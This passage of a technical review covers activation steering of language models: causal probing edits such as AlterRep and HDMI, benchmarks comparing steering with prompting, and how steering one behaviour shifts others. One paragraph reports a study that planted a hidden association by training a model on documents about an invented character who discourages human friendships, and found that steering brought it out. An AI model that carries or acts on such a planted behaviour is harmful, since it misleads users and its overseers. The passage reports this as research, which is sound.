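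AlterRep's best strength suggests that this matters. At α = 0.1, it adds back components only a tenth as large as the ones it deleted, on the other side, and that was enough to make the probe certain of the new value. If the leftover evidence for the old value had been strong, such a small push shouldn't have outweighed it. INLP may therefore have removed most of the usable information, despite its score of 0.33. (AlterRep may have used more than the eight directions in INLP's best setting, which would weaken this inference.)

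A researcher could also train a new probe on the edited states to help explain the low scores. If the new probe can still predict the subject's number, the removal was incomplete; otherwise, the problem was with the old probe. This probe would be an addition to Canby and colleagues' validation probes, which they deliberately don't train on edited states.

Unfamiliar states are a problem for experiments as well as for scoring. If a probe is unreliable on a state without grammatical number, the rest of BERT may be too, since it has never processed such a state either. A fall in accuracy after a removal could then come from the unfamiliar state rather than the missing property. Flipping to a common value mostly avoids this, which is a good reason to prefer flips for causal experiments even if the scores underrate removal methods. Flipping doesn't help when there is no natural value to flip to,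 or when the goal is to hide a protected attribute such as gender.

### HDMI: steering with the model's own word scores

HDMI (hidden-state driven margin intervention), which Khorasani and colleagues published in May 2026, needs no probe to guide the edit. For each sentence, the user names a source word, which the model would normally choose (such as "is"), and a target word, which it should choose after the flip (such as "are"). HDMI changes the hidden state to increase the margin, the target word's score minus the source word's score.

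At the last layer, a word's score is the dot product of the hidden state with that word's vector γ, plus a constant. The margin therefore increases fastest along the difference between the two word vectors:

u = γ(target) − γ(source)

HDMI takes K steps of size α in the direction of the gradient. Since the gradient at the last layer is always u, the steps add up to

h′ = h + K × α × u

When HDMI edits the last layer, it adds a steering vector made from two words, with a strength of K × α. At earlier layers the gradient depends on the hidden state, so HDMI has to recalculate it at each step. If several words are acceptable, the user can give a set for each side, such as "are" and "were" against "is" and "was", and HDMI adds up the scores on each side.

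Khorasani and colleagues prove that u is the best direction for a given amount of movement. If an edit can move the last hidden state by at most ε, the largest possible increase in the margin is ε × |u|, and moving along u achieves it. This follows from the fact that the margin changes by the dot product of u and the edit, which is greatest when the two point the same way. An edit that only tries to raise the target word's score moves along γ(target) instead, and the margin changes by

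ε × |u| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between u and γ(target). If that angle is more than 90 degrees, the margin shrinks. For example, let γ(target) be (1, 0) and γ(source) be (2, 1). A step of length 1 along (1, 0) raises the target's score by 1 but the source's by 2, so the model is now more likely to prefer the source word. A step of the same length along u, which is (−1, −1), increases the margin by 1.41.

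The theorem supports subtracting the source word, but it doesn't cover selectivity. A shorter edit will often disturb less, but u contains every difference between the two words, so HDMI also changes any other properties in which they differ. "Is" and "are" differ mostly in grammatical number.

Khorasani and colleagues also describe a version for editing longer texts, in which the user supplies the edited sentence and the calculation covers several upcoming words. To make the effect of the current hidden state on later words differentiable, the method replaces each predicted word with a weighted average of all the word vectors. Models have never been trained on such averages, and feeding them in quickly ruins the text. The method therefore uses them only to calculate the gradient and generates text from inputs that are very close to single words.

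### HDMI on Llama and Pythia

Khorasani and colleagues compared HDMI with AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They made all edits at the last layer. They tested on the same kind of Wikipedia sentences that Canby and colleagues used, and on several CausalGym datasets, each covering one grammatical pattern. The table compares HDMI's reliability with that of the best of the other three.

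| Sentences | Llama: HDMI | Llama: best other | Pythia: HDMI | Pythia: best other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, verb agreement | 0.87 | 0.77 (AlterRep) | 0.89 | 0.61 (FGSM) |
| Verb agreement with a prepositional phrase | 0.97 | 0.91 (FGSM) | 0.97 | 0.92 (PGD) |
| Reflexive pronouns with a prepositional phrase | 0.90 | 0.79 (AlterRep) | 0.95 | 0.94 (FGSM) |
| Subordinate clauses with a prepositional phrase | 0.95 | 0.97 (FGSM) | 0.85 | 0.70 (AlterRep) |
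| Filler-gap, nested clauses | 0.91 | 1.00 (FGSM) | 1.00 | 1.00 (FGSM and PGD) |
| Filler-gap, subject | 0.63 | 0.96 (FGSM) | 1.00 | 0.68 (AlterRep) |

HDMI's advantage on the Wikipedia sentences came from selectivity. On Llama, its completeness was 0.94, about the same as AlterRep's 0.95, but its selectivity was 0.81, compared with AlterRep's 0.65. FGSM and PGD did much worse on Llama, with reliabilities of 0.42 and 0.47. This agrees with the preprint's finding that a linear flip beats the gradient methods at the last layer. But the finding doesn't hold for every model, since on Pythia AlterRep scored only 0.49 and both gradient methods scored 0.61.

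Khorasani and colleagues' results on Llama don't support their abstract's claim that HDMI is consistently more reliable than earlier methods. HDMI scored lower than FGSM on three of the sets in the table, and it came last of the four methods on the subject version of filler-gap, with a selectivity of 0.47. It also scored lower than AlterRep, which reached 0.77, on filler-gap sentences with a prepositional phrase. On Pythia, FGSM and PGD scored slightly higher than HDMI on that set.

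In filler-gap sentences, a word like "what" leaves a gap later in the sentence. "I know what the uncle grabbed" can end there, but "I know that the uncle grabbed" needs an object. The source and target tokens may therefore be a full stop and a pronoun such as "him", which differ in far more than one grammatical property. HDMI's vector u contains all of those differences, which could well be why its selectivity is so poor on one of the filler-gap sets.

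HDMI's competitors were also not at their best. On some Pythia tasks, the probes that guide AlterRep, FGSM and PGD were only about 70% accurate, and Khorasani and colleagues had to give them more training data to stabilise the results. On Llama, PGD's completeness was just 0.33 for reflexive pronouns with a prepositional phrase, so the validation probe still gave the original value a higher probability on average after the edit. Not depending on such a probe is a practical advantage for HDMI, but outperforming a method whose probe has failed shows little about which kind of edit is better.

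The larger problem with the comparison is that HDMI receives the source and target words for every test sentence. Using it on "The boy with the keys" requires knowing that the model would choose "opens" and that the plural form is "open". AlterRep needs training examples labelled singular or plural, which HDMI does not, but it can then flip the number in a new sentence without any information about the verb. A fairer test would give HDMI one fixed set of words for all sentences, such as "are" and "were" against "is" and "was", and measure how well it flips the number for other verbs.

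Causal probing is meant to test whether the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb. This extra information makes the result close to circular, because HDMI pushes the model directly towards the other verb, and a change of verb therefore doesn't show that the model uses number. At the last layer, the edit can affect later words only through the word the model picks, because no further layer processes the edited state. Swapping the verb in the output would produce the same sentence. The validation probe does register a change in number, but, as with BERT, it may only be detecting which verb comes next.

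HDMI would be more useful for research if applied to earlier layers, because later layers would then process the edited state. A researcher could push an early hidden state towards "are" and check whether the model also switches to "they" later in the text, even though "they" was not a target of the edit. HDMI's last-layer results on agreement are already good for someone who only wants a particular word at a particular point. But many steering goals, such as making a chatbot more polite, cannot be specified with a pair of words like "is" and "are".

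## How do steering methods compare on open-ended text?

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods using a suite of tests called SteerScope. The best steering methods made models express a concept more strongly than a written instruction did, but every method that edits hidden states and beat prompting in this way also had larger side effects on average. Steering may still suit someone who needs a very strong effect. Methods that learn their edits by training generally did better than difference-of-means vectors and sparse-autoencoder features. The tests covered only two fairly small models.

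### The main families

A difference-of-means vector takes only two averages and a subtraction to compute, with no training. For each concept, Yang and colleagues used 72 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one expresses the concept.

Sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features need no training for each concept either, because the autoencoder has already found a large set of directions. In the procedure that *Steering LLMs?* follows, the autoencoder breaks the hidden state into components, and the researcher sets one of them to a high value. The autoencoder then rebuilds the hidden state, and the researcher adds back whatever it had failed to reconstruct. Choosing the component is hard because its label usually describes the texts in which it is active, and raising its value may affect the output in some other way.

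Other methods learn the edit by gradient descent without changing the model's weights. ReFT-r1 learns one direction that makes example replies about the concept more likely. LoReFT edits a small subspace of the hidden state at several layers. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, instead trained an edit to imitate prompting. They ran a model on the same reply with and without a prompt asking for the concept, and trained the edit to reproduce the difference in hidden states. Their A-PSR method edits every layer and uses a learned gate to set the strength of the edit for each token. S-PSR does the same at a single layer.

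A second network can also generate the edit. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that takes a description of the concept and the steered model's hidden states, and outputs a steering vector. The network can therefore steer towards concepts that weren't in its training data. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAS, whose second network moves the hidden state in three steps and recalculates the direction at each one.

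Researchers compare these methods with prompting and fine-tuning. SteerScope includes two kinds of prompting. In the main one, another language model writes an instruction for each concept. The simpler one uses a fixed sentence with the concept's name filled in. SteerScope also includes ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights, and LoRA, which trains small additions to them.

### AxBench

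Wu and colleagues' AxBench tests 500 concepts on each of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It scores each reply from 0 to 2, using the harmonic mean of its ratings for concept, relevance and fluency. The table gives scores on new instructions for concepts that the trained methods saw in training. The scores for FLAS, A-PSR and HyperSteer come from the researchers who developed those methods.

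| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE features | 0.151 | 0.191 |

In AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), prompting beat every steering method tested. Three newer methods now score higher than prompting, although HyperSteer's lead is tiny.

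These leads depend partly on how AxBench scores replies. A reply that would have scored 0 without steering scores 1.2 if steering adds the concept weakly and makes the reply only loosely relevant, with ratings of 1, 1 and 2. A method can therefore gain a lot by expressing the concept more often, even if its replies become less relevant. Heyman and Vandeputte found that A-PSR beat prompting because it expressed the concept more strongly, and that relevance dropped noticeably on the smaller model.

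FLAS also needs much more training data than most of its competitors. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts. When they varied the number, it began to outscore prompting on unseen concepts somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. With the full set, it beat prompting by 0.253 on the smaller model but only 0.022 on the larger one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller model's score was about ±0.05, so the 0.022 lead on the larger model may well be noise.

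SAE features scored low partly because their labels were poor. *Steering LLMs?* matched features to tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. Several sets of these features scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still scored higher. The paper describes feature steering as a controlled form of damage to the model, more useful for research than in a product.

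### What SteerScope measures

AxBench covers only two kinds of side effect, loss of relevance and loss of fluency. SteerScope has 15 metrics, eleven of them for side effects:

- relevance to the instruction, and fluency
- language understanding, general knowledge and mathematics
- compliance with precise instructions, such as a required format
- truthfulness
- two measures of social bias
- how often the model answers harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

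The other four measure how strongly the reply expresses the concept, how well steering works in other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much the result depends on which examples are in that data.

Yang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of the same two Gemma-2 models on 500 concepts taken from SAE feature labels. They ran the less resource-intensive tests on all 500 concepts and the more intensive ones on 50. They tested ordinary fine-tuning on only 20 because of the resources it required. All single-layer methods edited layer 20.

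To combine the eleven side effects, they first put each change on a common scale:

degradation = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the scale

They reverse the sign for measures where lower scores are better, such as bias. The composite side-effect score averages the eleven degradations, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

For example, suppose relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, a degradation of 0.20. Knowledge falls from 60% to 55%, false refusals rise from 10% to 13%, and nothing else changes. The composite is then (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.03) / 11, or about 0.025, which barely reflects a fall in relevance that users would easily notice.

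Damage to the model can also count as an improvement in the composite. A model that has become incoherent may stop refusing harmless requests, and one that guesses at random shows little consistent social bias. Scores on multiple-choice tests can't fall much below chance. If a model starts at 60% on the truthfulness test, which has two options per question, guessing would lower its score by only ten points. The composite therefore probably understates the harm from very strong steering.

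### The results

A-PSR, at the strengths that gave it its best overall scores, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Yang and colleagues found no activation method that, at any strength they tried, both expressed the concept more strongly than prompting and had lower composite side effects.

The next table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on the components that AxBench also measures. The figures come from a separate test with 50 concepts and 20 English instructions per concept. Every method runs at one chosen strength. Scores range from 0 to 2, and all changes are relative to the unsteered model.

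| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompting, fixed sentence | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
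| SAE features | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

A-PSR's concept gain was about a third larger than prompting's, but it lost more than four times as much relevance. The difference-of-means vector was much worse than prompting in every column. It lost about 0.8 points of fluency for each point of concept gain, compared with 0.05 for A-PSR.

FLAS does worse here than on AxBench, possibly because SteerScope trained it on 500 concepts instead of 16,000. But if SteerScope tests the concepts it trains on, this can't be the whole explanation, because the benefit Jin and colleagues measured from training on more concepts was for unseen concepts.

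Some of the lost relevance may also come from the training examples. They were written under an instruction to produce replies related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", so a method trained on them may learn to go off topic. The prompts came from a similarly permissive instruction, so this doesn't clearly give prompting an advantage. Both approaches might lose less relevance if the instructions were to include the concept only where it fits.

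Relevance and fluency also seem to account for little of A-PSR's damage on the larger model. In the same 50-concept test, A-PSR lowered that model's relevance by 0.20 points and its fluency by 0.10, or 0.10 and 0.05 after scaling. Its composite of 0.12 in the main test implies a total drop of about 1.3 across the eleven metrics. If relevance and fluency fell by similar amounts in that test, the other nine metrics fell by about 0.13 each on average. A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench, which doesn't measure those nine.

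### Why compare whole curves?

Each method has its own scale for strength, so comparing them all at a strength of 1 would be meaningless. In SteerScope, difference of means scored best overall on the smaller model at a strength of 0.8, while ODESteer, which moves the hidden state in many steps, scored best at 140. Comparing each method at its best strength is fairer, but the best strength depends on how one weighs the effect on the target against the damage.

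Heyman and Vandeputte steered Qwen2.5-7B towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. They adjusted each method until its replies reached the same coherence, then compared how strongly the replies showed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100. At a coherence of 80, a difference-of-means vector scored 74.8 and a vector learned from example replies scored 69.5. At the coherence that prompting achieved, the difference-of-means vector scored 34.8 and the learned vector scored 51.8. Which vector looks better therefore depends on how much coherence one is willing to lose.

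In this test, A-PSR outscored prompting at the same coherence, by 83.9 to 71.6 on Qwen and by about one point on two Llama models. These results don't conflict with SteerScope's, because coherence is only one side effect of steering.

Yang and colleagues plotted concept expression against the composite side effect at 14 strengths for most adjustable methods. Side effects generally grew with the effect on the target, as the theory in the earlier section on strength would suggest. At its chosen strength, A-PSR has a larger effect than prompting but also more side effects. At no tested strength did it have both a larger effect and fewer side effects than prompting.

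Prompting appears as a single point because it has no strength setting, and Yang and colleagues count adjustable strength as an advantage of steering. But changing a prompt's wording can have a similar effect. On Gemma-2-9B, the instruction written by another model raised concept expression by 1.08 points and lowered relevance by 0.04. The fixed sentence, which tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense, raised concept expression by 1.45 and lowered relevance by 0.51. A-PSR raised concept expression slightly less, by 1.41, but also lost less relevance. Testing prompts of intermediate strength would give prompting its own curve and make the comparison fairer.

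Developers can also combine prompting with steering, which SteerScope doesn't test. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this combination on formatting instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, adding S-PSR to the prompt raised compliance from 85.7% to 93.1%, while coherence barely changed, from 94.8 to 94.6. On Mistral 7B, compliance rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

### Does the ranking depend on the weights?

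When Yang and colleagues replaced the equal weights with random weights close to equal, no competing method ever beat prompting on both the target and the composite. Competing methods beat prompting on both more often when a few metrics had most of the weight.

This is good evidence that steering has not made prompting obsolete, but it doesn't show that prompting is best for everyone. The method that expresses the concept most strongly would pass the same test regardless of its side effects, because no other method could beat it on the target. A user who needs a concept gain of 1.3 on the smaller model can't get it from either of SteerScope's prompts.

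The separate metrics often rank methods differently, especially on the smaller model. The false refusal metric stands out most, because its rankings had weak or negative correlations with those of most other metrics. A developer who mainly cares about refusals should therefore look at that metric directly.

### When weak steering helps

At low strengths, some methods improved scores they were not meant to affect. To find out why, Yang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B in the opposite direction while it answered general knowledge questions. Some of the gains disappeared or became losses. A general benefit from small disturbances would appear in both directions, so they conclude that the concepts interact with the model's ability to answer the questions.

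This fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory if the model isn't perfectly trained for the task, since steering in one direction may then help while steering in the opposite direction hurts. But these gains are side effects, so a developer who adds a vector for one concept has no particular reason to expect better answers about history, and the gain may disappear with another concept.

### Other languages and small datasets

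Steering methods that work in English often work in other languages too, but they tend to do more damage there, which English-only tests would miss. Yang and colleagues gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, keeping each method's strength fixed. On Gemma-2-2B, 11 of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare reduced relevance more than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. For example, HyperSteer's concept gain stayed at about 0.8, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72 and its loss of fluency from 0.16 to 0.45.

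On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its overall gain in other languages, compared with 92% for A-PSR and 46% for difference of means. But on Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR kept 96% and prompting kept 95%. The judge's three questions don't cover whether a reply is in the user's language, so a steered model that answered a Korean question in English might not score any lower.

Prompting also needs no labelled examples. With only 24 examples per concept, A-PSR improved the overall score by 0.63 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger one, compared with 0.79 and 1.06 for prompting. HyperSteer and difference of means kept more of their full effect when data was scarce, although difference of means had a small effect even with all the data.

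### How much can an AI judge establish?

Only two of SteerScope's eleven side-effect metrics, relevance and fluency, use GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Llama 3.1 8B is the judge for harmful requests and false refusals, and the other seven metrics use answer keys or automatic checkers. The evidence of damage therefore doesn't depend mainly on one model's ratings.

The score for concept expression, however, depends entirely on GPT-4o-mini. *Steering LLMs?* found several replies that closely or fully matched the intended topic but got 0 for the concept from AxBench's judge. In a small trial, Danish students gave some higher scores than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured particular methods. If the judge misses the concept equally often for all methods, their ranking should stay the same. The large gap between A-PSR and difference of means is almost certainly real, but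 the judge's errors could easily produce a difference of a few hundredths.

The judge also saw only short replies, of at most 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words), so SteerScope can't show whether a steered model starts repeating itself or becomes incoherent in a long essay.

### Would larger models behave differently?

Prompting probably becomes harder to beat as models get better at following instructions. On AxBench, prompting scores 0.731 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.075 on the 9-billion one, and Sun and colleagues note that small Gemma models are weaker at following instructions than the leading open models. But two sizes from one family are too few to extrapolate from. The edit at layer 20 also comes about 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% through the larger one.

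Earlier evidence from a larger model was mixed. *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) tested 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and politics. Accuracy on general knowledge stayed fairly stable for all of them at steering strengths between −5 and 5, which Anthropic called the "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside that range.

Even within the sweet spot, steering could change behaviours other than the target. When the strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias rose from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score increased by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration more than steering with a feature for immigration did. But a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested without lowering accuracy on the bias test. In preliminary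 experiments, Anthropic found that prompting was about as sensitive and specific as feature steering, which is consistent with the later results.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters lose when steered. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that picks SAE features automatically from a written request. The models answered 171 knowledge questions with step-by-step reasoning while Auto Steer pushed them towards one of 14 behaviours, such as being funny or concise. GPT-4o-mini rated the behaviour from 1 to 5.

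| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Compared with prompting, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the smaller model and 13.5 on the larger one. Coherence also fell, from 4.62 to 2.24 out of 5 on the smaller model and from 4.94 to 3.89 on the larger one. The drop in accuracy varied widely between behaviours. On the 8B model, steering towards being educational and accessible reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options, while steering towards conciseness left it at 60.8%. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to formatting errors, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model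 didn't mark it with the required tag.

They conclude that prompting offers the best balance, but on the 70B model it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 points, and a change that small will naturally preserve accuracy. The table shows that Auto Steer reduced accuracy, but it gives little evidence of how much accuracy prompting would lose if it changed behaviour as much as Auto Steer did.

Sprejer and colleagues also used only Auto Steer's default strength. Anthropic's results make it plausible that a lower strength would have kept much of the change in behaviour with less loss of accuracy. The study therefore shows what users would get with the default settings, and the best achievable trade-off for SAE features in a 70-billion-parameter model could be considerably better.

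## Which other behaviours change, and can this be predicted?

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others. Ong and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models, and steering one behaviour shifted an average of 22 to 33 of the 66 others they measured. A forecast based on unsteered text can often predict whether a behaviour will become stronger or weaker, but it is poor at predicting which behaviours will change most.

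### Computing one cell

Ong and colleagues report their results for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in a cross-effect matrix. Each row is a behaviour they steered, each column is a behaviour they measured, and each cell shows how steering the row's behaviour affected the column's. The 67 behaviours include writing tests for code, using analogies, showing empathy and refusing risky requests. A behaviour got a row only if steering reliably moved its own score in the intended direction, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

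To fill a row, they steered the model at five evenly spaced strengths, from negative to positive, and sampled four replies at each strength for each of 96 prompts. A judge model then scored the replies, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt and each measured behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores and took its slope. Then:

side effect = average slope across prompts × width of the strength range

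Suppose the steering strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04 and the empathy scores on one prompt are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.4 / 0.08 = 5. If the average slope over all prompts is 3, the value in the cell is 3 × 0.08 = 0.24. This is the difference in score between the two ends of the range, so the change from the unsteered model is about half that.

To keep the text from breaking down, Ong and colleagues looked for the widest range of strengths for each steering vector in which every sampled reply passed two tests. The reply's perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, could rise by at most 20%. A measure of unique content, which falls when a reply repeats itself, had to stay at or above 0.3. At the limit, vectors were 0.8% to 10% as long as a typical hidden state in the Gemma models and 30% to 80% as long in Qwen, so the sizes of side effects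 are comparable only within a model.

To rule out noise, the study tested whether each average slope differed from zero by more than its variation across prompts could explain. It also corrected for testing thousands of cells, so that only about 5% of the flagged ones should be false alarms. Matrices built from separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. Random vectors moved scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the normal strength, although that check covered just six cells.

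### What else changes

Side effects were detectable in 33% of pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen. The median detected effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The median across all pairs would be lower, because the method mostly misses effects smaller than about 0.10 points. Only 7% of the detected effects on Gemma-3-4B exceeded half a point, compared with 22% to 23% on the other two models.

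Some changes in other behaviours were much larger. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative (how often it offers unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. Steering it towards minimal answers lowered its use of examples by 0.92 points.

A trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounts for about 64% of the variance and appears in all three models. It works like giving each steering vector one number and each measured behaviour another, then multiplying the two to predict the vector's effect on that behaviour. Behaviours such as initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation in steps are at the elaborate end, and punchy copy and minimal answers are at the terse end.

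A vector's number on this scale correlates at 0.93 to 0.94 with how much it lengthens replies, so a developer could learn a lot about a vector's side effects by checking whether replies get longer. The pattern persisted after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, so the judge's reaction to length doesn't seem to create it. Overlapping definitions don't explain it either, since the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered replies accounted for only 9% to 10% of their variance.

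The pattern accounts for less of the effect on safety behaviours. On the Gemma models, it accounted for 41% to 43% of the squared size of the effects on four core safety behaviours, compared with about 70% for all behaviours. On Qwen, the figure for the safety behaviours was 60%.

Other work also finds that side effects follow patterns. When an intervention on one category of behaviour affects another, *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes the effect to subspaces that the categories share. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) tested 12 style features that developers often request in prompts and found that prompting has consistent side effects too. For example, asking for conciseness made a model seem less expert. Some of the elaborate-versus-terse pattern therefore probably reflects how models write in general, whatever the method of control.

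### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Many researchers check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This assumes that if steering towards behaviour A affects behaviour B, steering towards B affects A in the same way. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. This is plausible because a thorough answer includes what is unknown, while an answer focused on uncertainty may cover fewer other points.

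Among pairs with detectable effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Ong and colleagues retested these reversals and found nearly all of them again.

A symmetric score gives the same number whichever of two behaviours is steered, so it cannot predict both effects correctly when they differ. If steering A raises B by 0.3 and steering B lowers A by 0.2, the best single prediction is 0.05, which is off by 0.25 in both cases.

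Cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in side effects on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen. These figures are low mostly because cosine similarity is a poor measure of even the symmetric part of the side effects, rather than because the effects are asymmetric. When Ong and colleagues split each matrix into a symmetric part and a remainder, the remainder held only 35% to 41% of the matrix's squared size. Excluding each behaviour's effect on itself would raise that share somewhat, but a perfect symmetric score would probably still capture more than half of the matrix.

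A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also fails as a safety check, because it did not correlate positively with the vector's measured effect on refusals in any of the three models.

Steering can also bring out an association that a model learned in training but doesn't show in its normal behaviour. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) planted one such association by training Qwen3.5-9B on documents about an invented character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The trained model did neither by default, but steering it towards the rubber-duck style made it discourage human friendships in up to 70% of replies. With two other planted pairs, steering towards one behaviour produced the other in up to 60% and 90% of replies. The same kind of steering had no such effect on a model that hadn't been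 trained on the documents.

Hahm and colleagues then subtracted the second behaviour's direction from each steering vector. The highest side-effect rates across many layers and strengths were still 60% to 80%. Each rate probably comes from only ten replies, so the exact figures are imprecise. But the result agrees with Bhandari and colleagues' experiment on personality traits, where removing the overlap didn't prevent side effects either.

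### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method treats the two behaviours differently. It represents the steered behaviour by its steering vector v and the measured behaviour by a probe r. The probe is a linear model that predicts the judge's score from a hidden state four or five layers after the edit. Between the two is a propagation map W, a linear approximation of what the layers in between do to a hidden state. The forecast is

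predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

The probes and the map learn from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model. Measuring the whole matrix takes about 128,000 steered ones.

An invented example shows how this can produce side effects with opposite signs. Let the steering vectors be (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0, 1) for disclosing uncertainty, with probes (1, −1) and (0.5, 1) respectively. If the layers in between change nothing, steering towards thoroughness changes uncertainty disclosure by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5, and steering towards uncertainty disclosure changes thoroughness by 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1. The cosine between the steering vectors is 0, so predicting from it that neither behaviour affects the other would be wrong.

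The map matters because the layers in between can reverse an effect. If they turn (0, 1) into (1.5, 1), the second forecast becomes 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so thoroughness should rise rather than fall.

### How good are the forecasts?

The table shows how well several methods ranked the side effects of a steering vector that Ong and colleagues held out. For each model, it covers the 37 to 46 behaviours that had reliable probes. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means a ranking no better than chance.

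| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probe without the map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with the map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the most similar vector's measured effects | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The full method predicts better than cosine similarity but is still far from the best possible. It put pairs of measured behaviours in the right order 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

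The forecast is more useful for predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall. Among the tenth of cells with the largest predicted effects, it got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of the cells it flagged itself, and in a matched comparison the difference between the two methods was too small to rule out chance. A high cosine similarity is therefore some evidence of a side effect's direction, though a low one does not rule out a side effect. The forecast's clearer advantages are its better rankings and its ability to cover behaviours that have no working steering vector.

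The behaviour being measured explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the choice of steering vector explained 5% to 15%. Listing the behaviours that other vectors had moved most was therefore a better way to find large effects than the forecast. Two or three of the first five behaviours on that list were usually among the most affected tenth, compared with one or two for the forecast. The list requires measured side effects from other vectors, so it would suit a developer who steers the same model often, while the forecast is more useful for a new model.

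The scores in the table are slightly higher than should be expected for a new model, however. Ong and colleagues used the measured side effects of other behaviours to choose the map's one adjustable setting, which limits the size of its coefficients. With a fixed setting, the scores were 0.269, 0.326 and 0.352, and for both Gemma models the map no longer improved on the probe alone.

Most of the error comes from the probes. Replacing the map's prediction with the actual change in the hidden state improved the score on only one of the three models. When Ong and colleagues instead refitted the probes to measured side effects, the scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The hidden states evidently contain much of the necessary information, but a probe trained on ordinary text extracts it poorly. It would probably also miss a planted association like Ducky's, because the behaviour never appears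 in its training text.

The method predicts rankings and signs, but not how many points a score will change. The measurements also depend on an AI judge, and the human check of that judge was weak. One of the researchers corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviours, and the corrected ratings agreed well enough with the judge's on only four. The judge agreed much better with a second AI judge, but two models can share the same errors.

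### Side effects on safety

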